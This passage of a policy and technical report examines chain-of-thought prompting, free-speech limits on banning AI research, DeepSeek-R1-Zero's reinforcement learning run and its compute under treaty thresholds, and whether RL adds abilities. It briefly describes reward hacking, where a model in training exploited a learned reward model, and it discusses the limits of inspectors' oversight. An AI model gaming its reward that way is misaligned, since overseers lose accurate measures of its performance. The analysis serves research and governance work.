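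The order of the operations also matters. Each token passes through the same number of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations the model can do before it outputs a token. Once it has written that 23 − 20 = 3, it can use the 3 as input to the next calculation. Gwern describes this as using the output as working memory, and suggests that models did not do it by default because people seldom show their work in the text that models learned to imitate.

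Gwern also gives a simple formula. If a problem has n steps, each step succeeds with probability P, and any error spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. With five steps, increasing P from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 59% to 95%. Writing the steps out increases P because each one becomes an easier problem. The formula also fits the poor results of small models, which make too many errors on individual steps to gain much from writing them out.

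Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone is enough. They had two models write a row of dots before answering, one dot for each character in the equation the problem called for, and the scores were about the same as with standard prompts. Scores were also about the same when the models gave the answer before the steps. The second result is good evidence that the content of the steps matters and that they have to come before the answer. The test with dots is less conclusive because an equation is much shorter than a written solution, so the dots added less computation.

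Chain-of-thought prompting is hard to classify as either elicitation or extension. Reynolds and McDonell argued that a prompt mostly directs a model to a task it has already learned, which would make the method elicitation. GPT-3 could indeed already do each small step. But if the whole calculation doesn't fit into the forward passes that a direct answer allows, writing out the steps lets the model solve a problem it couldn't solve by answering directly.

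### From a prompt to a training method

Users don't have to ask for steps if training makes a model write them anyway. Wei and colleagues noted that writing enough solutions by hand for fine-tuning could be prohibitively expensive, but suggested that synthetic data might solve the problem. A developer can prompt a model for steps, keep the solutions that end in the right answer and train the model on those. According to Gwern, training on such text had become standard by 2023 and had produced large gains. Developers then used reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that led to correct answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024 and after. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

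Models still depend on the written steps. A 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in the directory, estimates that frontier models without a chain of thought succeed about half the time on problems that would presumably take a person three minutes.

Asking a model to reason in steps matters much less than it once did. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, says that "think step by step" adds less on GPT-4 than on earlier models, but gives no figures. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought whether or not anyone asks, so the phrase should add even less now. Other kinds of prompting still help, such as describing a task precisely or supplying facts that the model lacks. Users may yet find another trick that works as well as this one did in 2022.

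Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes the episode as a warning about safety evaluation. The paper by Wei and colleagues appeared 19 months after the one that introduced GPT-3, so people took that long to learn that a released model was much more capable than they had thought. Testing before release may therefore miss important abilities. However, players needed only a couple of months to find the method, so the delay was much shorter for anyone who followed them. The comparison also overstates what GPT-3 could do in 2020, because the OpenAI models that Wei and colleagues tested had been trained further since then.

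### Who would have needed permission

The book's treaty would have let everyone from the AI Dungeon players to Kojima and colleagues continue, because it exempts prompting. The November agreement is unclear on this point. Its notes extend the ban to better ways of running a trained model, so officials who followed them would have had to decide which of these people were doing research.

Robertson stated a hypothesis, published his transcripts and reported what went wrong, which is research by most ordinary definitions. A player who got a wizard to multiply two numbers was playing a game, even though the player and Robertson were finding out the same thing. A rule limited to universities and companies would have covered only the professionals, who published well over a year after the players had made the idea public. A rule based on effect would have covered the players too, but nobody measured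 the effect well until 2022.

A government trying to restrict this research might have turned to the companies that ran the models. The players reached GPT-3 through Latitude and OpenAI, and Kojima and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's models through its interface in April and May 2022. OpenAI could in principle have looked for people who tested prompts systematically, but it would have had trouble distinguishing them from customers who had many arithmetic problems to solve. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody is in a position to monitor their prompts.

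Protecting the discovery would not have protected its main application, fine-tuning models to write out steps. This is a training method, so Article VIII of either draft could restrict research on it. Under the book's treaty, players could have published the trick freely, but developers might have needed permission to study how to build it into their next model.

### The free-speech objection

Both drafts would forbid people to publish prohibited research. In the United States, such a rule would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A treaty would not exempt the rule from this requirement. In Reid v. Covert (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it.

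Sunstein (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI might raise serious First Amendment issues if they affect human speakers or readers. A ban on publishing prompts would affect both, because people write prompts in ordinary language and other people read them. An article in the legal publication Lawfare similarly argues that AI constitutions, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave, contain protected expression even though their purpose is to shape a machine.

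Much of the wider debate is about what models write. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, rests its case first on the public's right to information. On this view, Americans are entitled to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, even if no human wrote the text. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text, and that an answer is no more the speech of the person who asked than another human's answer would be. If he is right, the government has more freedom to restrict the use of models. But his argument doesn't support banning a blog post about prompting, because a human wrote it.

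Courts have considered a related question, whether the First Amendment protects computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and federal rules required a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that source code used in this way was protected expression. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it has little force as precedent. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

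A government order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people to justify such an order. Few discoveries about prompting could meet that test, and the people who made them would rarely know in advance which ones did.

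Defenders of research restrictions can point to United States v. The Progressive (1979), in which a federal district court ordered a magazine not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons counts as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government. The judge reasoned that information with enough destructive potential could endanger life, and with it the right to speak.

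The precedent is weak, however. It comes from a single trial court, and no higher court ruled on the order because the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The case also concerned a weapon whose effects were known. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper on MIRI's website, finds no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. He concludes that restraints on publishing AI research would survive only with hard evidence of danger. The letter also suggests that restraining one publisher may not stop others from releasing similar information. According to Gwern, several groups rediscovered chain-of-thought prompting independently, so an order against one author would probably not have kept it secret for long.

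Mark is more optimistic about licensing AI models, and argues that First Amendment protection does not rule out regulation. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups material support, including training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The ruling helps a government that wants to act before any disaster. But the law concerned help given to specific groups and left independent advocacy alone, whereas a published prompt is available to everyone.

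Courts have also upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The court accepted that code can be expressive but treated the order as aimed at the program's function. A government could argue that a prompt, like a program, is an instruction to a machine. That argument would be stronger against a long prompt written for a dangerous task than against a paper explaining that models do better when they write out their steps, since the paper's main function is to inform its readers.

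Requiring permits for publication instead of banning it would not remove the difficulty. The Supreme Court requires permit systems that restrict speech because of its content to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, with the burden of proof on the government. The November agreement does not define a "significant" gain toward superintelligence, so the term would hardly count as a clear standard.

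Mark's analysis is preliminary, and MIRI calls it a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. He wrote it as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supervised by Aaron Scher, who helped draft the November agreement. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models counts as speech. The objection is weakest against limits on large training runs, because a government can justify those by what the developer does with the chips, regardless of what anyone publishes about the result.

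## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning for reasoning at modest cost

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, without worked solutions to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from an existing base model and described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). While AI Dungeon players had to ask GPT-3 for intermediate steps, DeepSeek only rewarded correct answers, and the model's reasoning grew longer because longer reasoning produced more correct answers. The run took about 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at rental prices. Whether a treaty would allow a run of that size would depend on the details of its wording.

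### How the training works

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic. A short template contained instructions to write the reasoning before the answer, but no advice on how to reason.

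Ordinary programs verified the answers, assigning a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

The team also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. This happened when they used a neural network to reward helpfulness in a later model. The scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

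After the check, the software compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the rewards for the 16 answers are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The format reward doesn't affect the result if all 16 answers follow the format, since it adds the same amount to each.

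A correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one among the 16, but only 0.26 if 15 are correct. The training therefore puts the most weight on rare successes at hard questions. If the answers are all right or all wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16, so the base model has to be fairly good already.

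Finally, the software changes the weights. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The software looks for weights that increase the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The first part grows when good answers become more probable and bad ones less so. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more probable beyond the upper limit in one update brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which was 0.001 here, sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens in mistaken steps on the way to a correct result.

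This algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced about a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The previous standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same formula, with the same rewards of 0 and 1.

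### What the run achieved

DeepSeek tracked progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over many answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

DeepSeek-V3 is a stricter comparison because the company made it from the same base model by conventional post-training. The table also includes R1, the product that followed R1-Zero. All figures are percentages.

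| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
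| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general replies) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The gains are concentrated in subjects where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It followed instructions less well than the base model, which scored 58.6% on IF-Eval, and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. DeepSeek used learned judges of helpfulness only in the last stage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was feasible only once the earlier stages had firmly established the model's reasoning.

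Some of the improvement comes from longer answers, which take more computation each time someone uses the model. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. But extra computation does much less for a model without this training. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the AIME score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The test problems could also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with tests, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. On the 2025 AIME, which was held after the training, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of 15 problems and V3 solved 3.3, so leaked problems can't explain most of the gain. Researchers disagree about whether such gains come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones.

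### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. That is 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Generating the fine-tuning examples cost another $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000.

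Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented $294,000 as the cost of the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates of up to several hundred million dollars for the base model. The $294,000 also appears to leave out salaries and the preliminary experiments, which included trials on a model with 30 billion weights and two approaches the team abandoned.

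The smaller sum is the relevant one for a ban on improving existing models, though. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024, so anyone who wanted to repeat the run could download the base model instead of paying to train it, but they would still need the chips and a team able to operate them.

### The run in FLOP

DeepSeek didn't publish a FLOP count for R1-Zero, but there are two ways to estimate one. The first starts from the number of tokens the model generated during training. It generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek shows their average length only in a graph, but two other averages from the same project give a plausible range. The examples for fine-tuning R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, and the finished R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem on difficult competition mathematics. At those lengths, R1-Zero would have generated between 29 and 47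 billion tokens.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active weight, training on it takes six, and running the reference copy adds about two more. With 37 billion active weights, the total is 3.7 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and 1.1 to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP for the run. This rule of thumb leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

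The second estimate uses chip-hours. If an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, 101,000 chip-hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations in FP16. The actual number depends on the chips' average speed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at 3.75% of the base model's pre-training compute, apparently by comparing chip-hours. If the chips averaged the same speed as in pre-training, R1-Zero took 3.75% of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²³. That would be 34% of peak speed, which is high for reinforcement learning. At 10% of peak, the total is 3.6 × 10²² FLOP.

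| Basis | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, counting only weight updates | 5,355 to 8,793 tokens per answer | 0.6 to 1.0 × 10²² |
| Tokens, counting all the work | The same | 1.1 to 1.7 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours | 10% of peak speed | 3.6 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours | As busy as in pre-training | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The November agreement counts operations, not chip capacity, so the token estimate is closer to the relevant measure. That estimate implies that the chips ran at only 3% to 5% of peak speed, which is low but believable, because chips generating text one token at a time are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory.

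R1-Zero therefore probably falls between the agreement's two lower thresholds, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, so it would have needed approval but escaped the ban on larger post-training runs. But if the average answer was shorter than about 5,100 tokens, or if officials counted only the weight updates, the run could have been below 10²² and needed no approval. An inspector with only the record of chip-hours could not rule out that it was above 10²³.

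Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement allows outside inspected facilities, would need almost nine months to supply the same chip-hours. Memory would be a more immediate obstacle. DeepSeek's instructions for running the finished model are written for 16 H800s, and training takes several times as much memory. Anyone working out of inspectors' sight would almost certainly have to use a smaller model.

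### Replications on small models

Within about a week of R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley repeated the method on a small scale (*TinyZero*, 2025). They published the code, with instructions for training a model with 3 billion weights on two chips. Their task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 10 can make 34 as 4 × 6 + 10. A verifier for this game needs only a few lines of code.

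The model began with useless guesses but, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, eventually learned to propose an answer, check it and revise it. A model that the group trained on multiplication instead learned to split a large product into smaller ones and work through them in turn.

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported a claim that the group had replicated R1 itself. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, claimed only that they had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The group showed that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can teach a small model to search and to check its work on one type of puzzle. They did not reproduce R1-Zero's results in competition mathematics, science or programming, and there was no reason to expect those results from this training. At $2 an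 hour, $30 buys 15 hours on an H100, enough for at most 5.3 × 10¹⁹ FP16 operations. The lowest threshold in the November agreement is nearly 200 times higher.

DeepSeek's own attempts suggest why the broader results are harder to get from small models. Early in the project, the team tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The team concluded that the base model has to be large enough, and reported substantial gains on models with 32 billion weights or more. Yet in another of the team's experiments, a 7-billion-weight model specialized in mathematics scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. What a model learned in pre-training presumably matters too.

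Distillation can train small models to reason with less compute than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, after which it scored 47.0% on the AIME. Another copy scored 72.6% after only fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek's own models. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and the team went through them two or three times, so by the rule of thumb the fine-tuning took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is well below the reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in less than two days at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The reinforcement learning would have taken several times as much compute if the answers were about as long as R1-Zero's.

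A limit on reinforcement learning runs would therefore do little to stop small models from catching up with a reasoning model whose outputs are already available, but it would do more to slow the creation of a better reasoning model. DeepSeek expects that going further will take stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

### Larger runs and how well they pay

Developers of the most capable models now run reinforcement learning at a much larger scale than R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. By the token estimate, a run ten times the size of R1-Zero would take at least 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the November agreement would ban it.

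These figures are from 2025, and the companies disclose too little to extrapolate from them with confidence. The Epoch AI analysts who expected the growth of post-training compute to slow also pointed to a limit besides chips, which is how quickly developers can build training environments. An environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and scores the model's attempts.

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to know whether the results of larger runs are predictable. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, about four times as many as R1-Zero took, and on newer chips. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the training compute C increases:

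R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes 80% of the possible gain at four times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. They also did so for a larger model, where the curve was fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours and extended to 45,000. The validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this is good evidence that results are predictable on similar problems, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

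The study also shows how much the ceiling depends on the details of training. Changing the precision of the numbers in the model's last layer from 16 to 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The change removed small discrepancies between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. The choice of loss function, which turns advantages into changes to the weights, also moved the ceiling. Dividing by the standard deviation in the advantage formula made little difference.

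A cap on the size of runs would keep developers from improving a model by giving the same recipe more compute, but a better recipe improves results at every amount of compute. Finding one doesn't always take a large run. Khatri and colleagues began their comparisons with runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, and could extrapolate from the early part of a run once it was stable. But they warn that some methods that look better in small runs do worse in large ones.

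### Which parts a ban would reach

The November agreement would have applied most clearly to the run itself. DeepSeek used 512 chips, 32 times the number the agreement allows outside inspected facilities, so the run would have had to take place in an inspected facility. If the token estimate is right, the inspectors would also have had to approve it.

The algorithm, GRPO, would have been harder to restrict. Its main advantage when DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 was that it took less computation than PPO. The book's treaty restricts any such saving, but under the November wording officials would have had to call the saving dramatic to restrict it. Banning GRPO might not have prevented R1-Zero, because PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning in DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-weight model. PPO dates from 2017, and developers have widely used it to make chatbots follow instructions,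 so keeping it off the whitelist would also have disrupted ordinary post-training.

R1-Zero was new mainly in combining a strong base model, simple automatic rewards and a long reinforcement learning run without prior fine-tuning. Officials could reasonably have classed it as a new training method with a significant effect, at least in hindsight. Beforehand, their evidence would have been DeepSeek's first experiments, in which the smaller models failed to improve.

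The drafts handle environments least well. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning of this kind depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, and inspectors can count only the compute. Neither version of Article VIII has a category for problem sets or verifiers. The book's definition of methods for creating frontier models includes data generation, which might cover better ways of producing both. Under the November agreement, officials would have to rely on the general standard of research that materially advances toward superintelligence.

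They would also have trouble separating the environments from ordinary work. DeepSeek's problems came from exams, coding contests and bug reports for public software. For the contest problems, the team had an older model write programs that generated test cases, and kept the cases that caught incorrect solutions. Software companies need good tests for their own products, and evaluators need similar material to measure what a model can do, so a restriction on building it would affect many people who never train a model.

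The Berkeley group could have challenged a publication ban in an American court on free-speech grounds, but that objection would have been of little use to DeepSeek in China. To make much difference, a ban would have had to work before January 2025. By September 2025, according to Scientific American, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, and they could learn from the paper how to train another model in the same way.

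## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains in competition mathematics were elicitation if the base model could already solve most of the problems in at least some attempts, and extension if training enabled it to find solutions it could not have produced before. Whoever enforced a research ban that exempted elicitation would have to determine which had happened.

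In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities, partly because it needs so little data. Developers had fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million mathematics examples, yet reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gave much better results. A few thousand problems could hardly teach mathematics to a model that didn't know any. But the number of problems understates how much the model learns from, since R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Lambert also concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

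### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study the question with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Since nobody knows p, researchers generate n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for the problem is

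1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 78%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average over repeated samples. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

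A model can do badly on pass@1 and well on pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves only six. The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts.

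### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images, where the starting models had already received some fine-tuning.

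The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

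In another experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The results are percentages.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
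| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By the end, the model's average accuracy on the competition problems had nearly tripled, but it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems when given 256 attempts at each. The drop was much smaller earlier in training. When the team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the resulting models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts on the competition problems, and all six did on MATH-500. The later decline may be partly due to the small training set. At 128 problems per step, the model would have trained on each of the 2,000 problems about 29 times.

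Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. On the only two problems they checked, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k they tried, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger model.

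### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Their programming results are less open to this objection, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

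Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more answers. They used the same estimator but redefined c as the number of attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times. The researchers compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning.

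On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is better evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. But the two models differed little on two easier mathematics tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The method also depends on a judge that makes mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand and got similar results with stricter and looser voting rules.

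Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let q be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage that GRPO gives to correct reasoning is

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is positive whenever q is below 1, so training favors correct reasoning even though the verifier sees only the answer. This explains how training could make rare sound reasoning common. It doesn't explain how a model would find reasoning it never produces, because if q is zero there is nothing to reward.

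### Longer training and combined skills

Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they studied ended too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model began to explore. They trained for longer and on more varied problems. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they present evidence of behaviors that the base model did not show even under extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues note that Liu's team also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes such gains as depending on both training time and periodic resets of the model during training.

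A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) had similar results. About 86% of the amplification of the model's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps, when training mainly changed the format of the answers. The researchers continued training for 2,000 more steps after progress appeared to have stopped, and accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

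Showing that a skill is new is difficult when nobody knows everything in the pre-training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that change strings of text. They first made sure that a model could apply functions f and g separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations such as g(f(x)). The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than it had practiced. The skill also carried over to another task whose basic operations the model already knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

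Other experiments found less evidence of new abilities. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that required both. The training had left out problems that combined the skills, so the models could not earn a reward for combining them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

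That doesn't account for *Select and Improve* (2026), in which reinforcement learning did use combined problems. Models that had first learned from two-part examples improved on problems with three to five parts. Models without those examples did not improve, even though they had the individual skills. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that the models without two-part examples almost never solved a problem with three or more parts, and so received no useful feedback.

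Whether combining known skills counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Most mathematical proofs combine known steps, and few people would say that someone who finds one has only become more reliable at what they could already do. A ban that allowed any recombination of existing skills would allow a great deal.

### Training with random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

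| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random choice, with a 50% chance for each response | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A random reward can't teach a model mathematics, so the 21.4 points must come from something the model had already learned in pre-training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large gains by elicitation alone. However, the spurious rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo models. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards clearly did better. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

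The revised version of the paper attributes the random-reward gain to the clip function, which limits how far one update can usefully change a probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, because that would take it above 100%. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but the limit can cut short only its decreases. Over many updates, behaviors that were already likely become more likely.

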